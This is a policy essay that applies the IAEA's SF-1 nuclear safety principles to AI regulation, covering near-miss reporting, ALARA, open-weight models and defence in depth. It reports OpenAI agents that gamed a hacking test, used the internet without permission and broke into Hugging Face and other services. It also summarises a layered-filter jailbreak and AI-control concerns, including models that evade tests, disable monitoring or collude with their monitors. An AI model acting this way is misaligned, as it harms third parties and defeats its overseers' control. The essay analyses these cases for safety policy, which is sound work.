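In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

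The reviewers' agreement therefore rests on a kind of argument that weakens as models become more capable. A nuclear regulator with the same view of an applicant's methods could demand better evidence before start-up. METR had no such power, and it published its review months after the models came into use.

METR's independence is also limited. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it made no redactions. It did redact the work METR published in November, which was based on much greater access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the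 risks were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

In September Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, citing supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, which is the main difference between an evaluator and a regulatory body under SF-1. But METR's reviews are still useful because it has criticized Anthropic in public and can tell readers when redactions affect its findings.

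Even a proper regulator would face a scientific problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders can verify. Applied strictly, paragraph 3.15 might then block every new frontier model. The nuclear precedent is a little more encouraging, because regulators licensed early reactors long before they could estimate the probability of a meltdown. They compensated by requiring containment buildings and distance from cities, but distance offers no protection from an AI system connected to the internet.

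### Learning from near misses

Paragraph 3.17, also part of Principle 3, requires operators to find and analyse the precursors of accidents and to share the lessons. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The lessons did not reach other plants in time, and a similar sequence led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

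In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They were taking an internal test of their hacking skills and went looking for the answers. Three accounts, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) and the statement by OpenAI (2026), give this timeline:

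- **Around late May:** an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **28 July:** OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and said it was notifying the services' owners.
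- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report.

The events of May and June were precursors in SF-1's sense, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also found that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. Afterwards it tightened its controls, which slowed research, and delayed the release of a new model. This is the kind of response Principle 3 requires.

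OpenAI told Hugging Face, the public and its own safety committee about the incident, and invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Its statement doesn't mention a report to a government regulator. American nuclear operators, by contrast, must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Such an investigation may establish liability, but fear of liability also gives a company a reason not to disclose its next near miss.

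Finding near misses can also be difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents. In August it discovered a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. A reactor operator would rarely take seven months to detect a release from its site. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

### Principle 9: plans made before the emergency

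Principle 9 requires the licensee, the regulator and other parts of government to plan for emergencies together. Their plan must cover all reasonably foreseeable events and specify which conditions will trigger which protective actions, and they must practise it periodically.

Such criteria might have helped on 27 June. OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether the alert was serious enough to stop a test. A rule that any unauthorized internet access stops the test until someone has investigated would have removed much of that discretion. It would also have caused some needless interruptions, which nuclear operators accept with automatic reactor shutdowns.

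The authorities know whom to warn or evacuate around a nuclear plant, but AI agents can reach a computer anywhere. Hugging Face had detected the intruder and started to contain it before OpenAI's team got in touch. An emergency plan for AI would therefore need to include potential victims and give them a quick way to find out whose system is attacking them.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. This ability would be one part of an emergency plan. But developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began in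 a structured test, so the developer would probably not have had to report it.

The American reviews before release have the same gap. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was the main cause of the July incident. SF-1 applies to every stage in the life of a facility, and an AI version would have to cover training and internal testing as well as public use.

### Principle 10 and models that nobody can recall

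Besides radon, the unregulated risks under Principle 10 include residues from old mines and contamination after an accident. The authorities should choose whichever worthwhile protective action brings the greatest benefit for its cost. SF-1 also makes governments responsible, under Principle 2, for "orphan sources", which are radioactive sources that never came under regulatory control or have been lost, abandoned or stolen. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and opened it, and four people died.

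Once an open-weight model is published, its developer loses control of it, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In this respect the model resembles an orphan source, because no single licensee can any longer monitor every copy, repair a fault or switch the model off. Recovery is also harder than with radiation, because nobody can collect every copy of a file the way the authorities in Goiânia could collect the caesium with detectors.

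The comparison is also unfair because open-weight models, unlike orphan sources, are useful to the public. Researchers can examine and modify them without a company's permission, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. No company or government can suddenly cut off access, as happened to users of Anthropic's models in June. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the July intrusion. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on open models, but its response to the intrusion supports his point.

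In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or a web search. They found that existing studies did not establish such a risk for most kinds of misuse. The test is still sensible, but its results may change because models have become much more capable since 2024.

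Household smoke detectors may be a better comparison than orphan sources. Many contain a little radioactive americium, but American households do not need a licence to own one. The company that distributes them does, and it must first show that they are safe in ordinary use and disposal and that a serious failure is unlikely. An equivalent rule for AI would require a licence to publish a model. The developer would have to show that the model was acceptably safe even after users had removed its safeguards, and most small models would probably pass easily.

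Such a rule would face legal and practical obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court decisions have left the US government limited room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. An American licence would also do little about models that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish.

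For models already in circulation, Principle 10 favours measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Tracking down individual copies would take far more resources and achieve little.

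## Can the risks of AI be justified, reduced and limited as radiation risks are?

SF-1's remaining five principles cover whether an activity's benefits outweigh its risks, how far operators must reduce those risks, how much risk one person may bear, how to protect distant and future people, and how to prevent accidents. Radiation protection applies these principles with numbers that AI safety mostly lacks.

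### Three principles in one system

None of Principles 4, 5 and 6 (justification, optimization and limitation) is enough alone. SF-1 explains in paragraph 3.25 that justification and optimization do not protect every individual. A power plant that benefits millions of people might keep its total dose low by sending the same fast, experienced welder to every contaminated pipe, but that welder would then bear most of the risk. Paragraph 3.26 adds that limits are not enough either, because they mark the most that the law allows, and an operator can stay below them without providing the best achievable protection.

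The dose limits are in GSR Part 3, the IAEA's Requirements document on radiation protection. Guzmán López-Ocón (2024), in *GSR Part 3 Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources*, gives them as 20 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years and with no more than 50 in any one year, and normally 1 millisievert a year for the public. Patients have no dose limit because they benefit from the X-ray that exposes them.

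The United States allows workers a radiation dose of up to 50 millisieverts a year. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist, told Pappas that, according to the linear model, a worker who received that much every year would add about 20 percentage points to their lifetime risk of cancer. Most workers receive far less, partly because operators have had to optimize protection as well as obey the limit.

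Optimizing protection requires putting a price on averted dose. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator expects operators to spend up to $100,000 to avert one person-sievert, which is the total dose when 1,000 workers each receive 1 millisievert. Shielding that costs $50,000 and averts 1 person-sievert is then worth buying. Spending another $500,000 to avert a further 0.1 person-sievert is not, because that comes to $5 million per person-sievert. But if a worker would exceed the dose limit without the extra shielding, the operator must buy it, find another way to cut the dose or cancel the work, even though the shielding costs more than $100,000 per person-sievert.

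Real prices can be higher. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC's July 2026 proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example, or $520,000 per person-sievert. At the ICRP's risk estimate of roughly 5 percent per sievert, that means spending about $10 million to prevent one cancer death.

### The American dispute over ALARA

President Trump's May 2025 order suggested replacing the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) rule with fixed limits, and led the NRC to propose dropping the rule. The NRC considered a pure pass-or-fail system but rejected it because scientists have not agreed on any dose below which radiation causes no cancer. The NRC cites an analysis that puts such a threshold, if one exists, at no more than 10 millisieverts.

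The NRC argues that, in practice, ALARA has gradually turned into an expectation that operators will use any available means of reducing doses, whether or not it is reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agrees, telling Pappas that "The 'reasonable' part got lost." The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says designers of new reactors face "a moving target" when they decide how much shielding to install, according to ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The IAEA's own training material gives this complaint some support, since Guzmán López-Ocón notes that optimization does not imply minimizing or eliminating risk.

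Under the proposal, an operator would not have to do anything more about a public dose below 0.25 millisieverts a year. Between 0.25 and 1 millisievert, it could use a cost-benefit analysis to show that further reductions were not worthwhile. A higher dose would need special permission. For workers, training would be compulsory above 1 millisievert a year, and individual monitoring would remain compulsory above 5.

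Critics expect doses to rise. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer, told Pappas that public doses are now well below 0.25 millisieverts and may not stay there without pressure from the regulator. The current objective for wastewater from nuclear plants is 0.03 millisieverts a year. Zhang reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists sees no technical basis for the change. Nieh replies in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that the dose limits remain and that clearer rules can improve safety.

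The NRC may be right about how ALARA worked in practice, but its remedy fits poorly with the linear model it has kept. On that model, a dose of 0.25 millisieverts carries a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 80,000, yet under the remedy an operator could lawfully decline to reduce the dose even if the reduction cost almost nothing. A firm price per person-sievert would have resolved much of the uncertainty without this result. The NRC argues that merely clarifying ALARA would not have solved the problem for long, and that its graded approach satisfies both GSR Part 3 and Article 15 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Industry is expected to save a modest $9.53 million a year.

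In July the NRC expected to finish the ALARA rule "in the coming months", according to McDermott, and public comments closed at the end of August, according to the National Law Review. On 22 October the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under Trump's order, which covers the use of test data from government demonstration reactors, as *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. The ALARA rule was apparently still pending then. AI rules that copy Principle 5 would therefore adopt a principle that the country with the most nuclear reactors may soon abandon.

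### The same calculation for AI

A developer might consider spending $50 million a year on a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. To judge whether the filter is worth the money, the developer would have to estimate how many people will seriously try to make such a weapon, how much the model improves their chances, and how many people would die if one of them succeeded.

Here are two sets of invented inputs, assuming that the filter works perfectly and that a life saved is worth $10 million:

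| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 10 |
| Added chance of success from the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths averted per year | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Value of the filter per year | $1 million | $1 trillion |

Depending on the inputs, the filter is either a waste of money or worth far more than its price, and today's evidence can't easily rule out either set of inputs. The engineer who priced the shielding didn't have this problem.

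AI risks differ from radiation risks partly in how exposure can be measured. The sievert weights each type of radiation for its effect on the body, so an engineer can add the dose from a chest X-ray to the dose from a reactor leak. Counting hours of use or requests would not measure AI risk in the same way, because a million requests for recipes may do no harm, while one answer about a virus may do a great deal.

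AI also lacks a curve that relates exposure to harm. For radiation, researchers use a linear model to extrapolate to low doses from higher ones, where they can detect the extra cancers. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe from which to extrapolate. The harm from an AI system's answer depends on who receives it and on how well other people have prepared, and both can change within months.

Finally, there is no agreed limit on AI risk, and copying the one for radiation would not work. A year's dose at the public limit of 1 millisievert carries a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. If AI could kill everyone at once, the same limit would permit a 1 in 20,000 chance of human extinction every year, or about 1 in 200 over a century. A limit on individual risk counts extinction the same as separate deaths that are equally likely for each person. Nuclear regulators have faced a smaller version of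 this problem, and Britain's ONR has a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people.

### Capability thresholds and uplift trials

Developers use capability thresholds as a partial substitute for dose limits. A developer defines a dangerous level of ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns existing weapons, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached it. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

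These thresholds are less like a dose limit than like the NRC's proposed graded approach, in which a rising dose triggers more protective measures. A developer that crosses one usually has to add safeguards, whereas a worker who reaches a dose limit must avoid further exposure. The thresholds also share the graded approach's weakness, since a developer whose model is just below a threshold has no duty under it to reduce the risk further. The developer also typically chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, while a nuclear operator must accept limits set by someone else.

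Uplift trials come closer to measuring harm. They compare people who have access to an AI model with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use the internet alone or the internet with AI models. The participants then attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

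About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

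This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Studies of low radiation doses face a similar difficulty, since detecting a small effect on a rare outcome takes an enormous sample. Unlike radiation, however, AI models change while researchers study them, and the ones in this trial were already out of date when the results appeared. A trial of novices is also weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist.

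### Who weighs the benefits?

Under Principle 4, the highest levels of government often decide whether to accept a risk, as when a state adopts nuclear power. In other cases the regulatory body may decide. According to the NRC, the laws passed by Congress and the licensing process satisfy the principle in the United States. Guzmán López-Ocón lists uses that cannot be justified, including radioactive toys and jewellery.

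The EU AI Act has a comparable list of banned uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. But no public body in Europe or the United States has to decide whether a new general-purpose model will do more good than harm before its developer trains it. In practice the developer decides, and it profits from the model while other people bear much of the risk.

Medicine may be a better precedent than nuclear power. Under paragraph 3.20 of SF-1, doctors first justify a type of procedure and then its use on a particular patient. Governments could likewise approve each use of AI separately, for instance allowing it for diagnosing cancer but not for sentencing criminals. This would work for harms that come from a particular use, but not for a model that helps a terrorist or escapes its developer's control, because nobody would have applied for permission for either.

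On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

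One test that California courts have used for unfairness weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, much like justification under SF-1. If the court applied it, a judge might have to weigh faster medical research against a disputed chance of catastrophe. A legislature is better placed to do that because it can hear from everyone affected and revise its decision later. But Congress has not made the decision, so it is understandable that the plaintiffs went to court.

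### People elsewhere and people later

Principle 7 extends protection to people far from a facility and to later generations. A reactor accident can contaminate a neighbouring country, but distance and dilution usually reduce the dose. AI agents can attack a computer on another continent as easily as one nearby. If a country assessed only the risks to its own citizens, it would overlook most of the people its models can reach.

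SF-1 also requires that future generations be adequately protected "without any need for them to take significant protective actions", and that whoever produces radioactive waste find a safe way to manage it. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities would probably fail this test, because other people would have to keep defending against it for as long as copies existed.

The comparison with waste is imperfect, though, because how long an AI model stays dangerous depends partly on people's defences. Half of any quantity of caesium-137 decays in about 30 years whatever anyone does. An AI model's files never decay, but the danger they pose may fade much sooner than that as people repair the software flaws the model can exploit. Better defences against biological weapons could take far longer to develop.

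### Three safeguards or one?

Principle 8 relies mainly on defence in depth, several independent levels of protection that must all fail before anyone is harmed. Suppose that three levels each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Suppose a single shared cause disables all three levels once in 1,000 times. The chance of total failure is then about 1 in 1,000, roughly a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth level barely helps if the same cause would disable it too. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment together, so having several generators did not save the reactors.

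AI developers also use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and isolate test systems from the internet. These layers can share causes of failure. A trick that defeats the model may also defeat a filter built from a similar language model, and one configuration error may disable both isolation and monitoring.

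McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested a pipeline with one filter on the user's request and another on the model's answer. An existing attack method never succeeded on a set of requests for help with catastrophic misuse. The researchers then worked out how to defeat each filter separately and combined the results into a single attack, which succeeded 71 percent of the time. Each filter made the attacker's work harder, but multiplying their separate failure rates would have made the pipeline look much safer than it was.

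Safeguards are harder to rely on when the AI system itself is the hazard. Unlike a leaking pipe, a capable model might notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, or it might disable its own monitoring. Its failures would cluster where the safeguards are weakest, and a record of successful tests would be less reassuring than it is for a pump. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) studied safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to subvert them. It points out that if one copy of a model monitors another, the copies might collude. A weaker model that developers have more reason to trust is a more independent monitor, though it will miss more.

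Nuclear security offers a better precedent for testing AI safeguards than reactor engineering does. Regulators specify the attackers that a plant must be able to repel, and in the United States mock attackers regularly test the guards. An equivalent exercise for AI would have testers, or another model, try to defeat all the safeguards at once. SF-1 allows for such an exercise because it requires operators to design safety and security measures together.

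### Nuclear-grade duties without the measurements

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked on nuclear plants, argued in TIME's *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023) that AI companies that say AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology should face comparably strict regulation and have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

SF-1 requires proof before an activity starts, so missing evidence counts against the applicant, even if nobody can yet produce the measurements that such proof needs. The uplift trial suggests that nobody can, as does METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment.

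The reply is stronger against numerical targets than against nuclear-style duties in general. A regulator could not sensibly demand proof that a model will cause a catastrophe less than once in a million years, because no known test could provide it. But even without a unit of AI risk comparable to the sievert, it could require developers to run dangerous tests without internet access, show that no single error disables every safeguard, and let outsiders try to break the safeguards.
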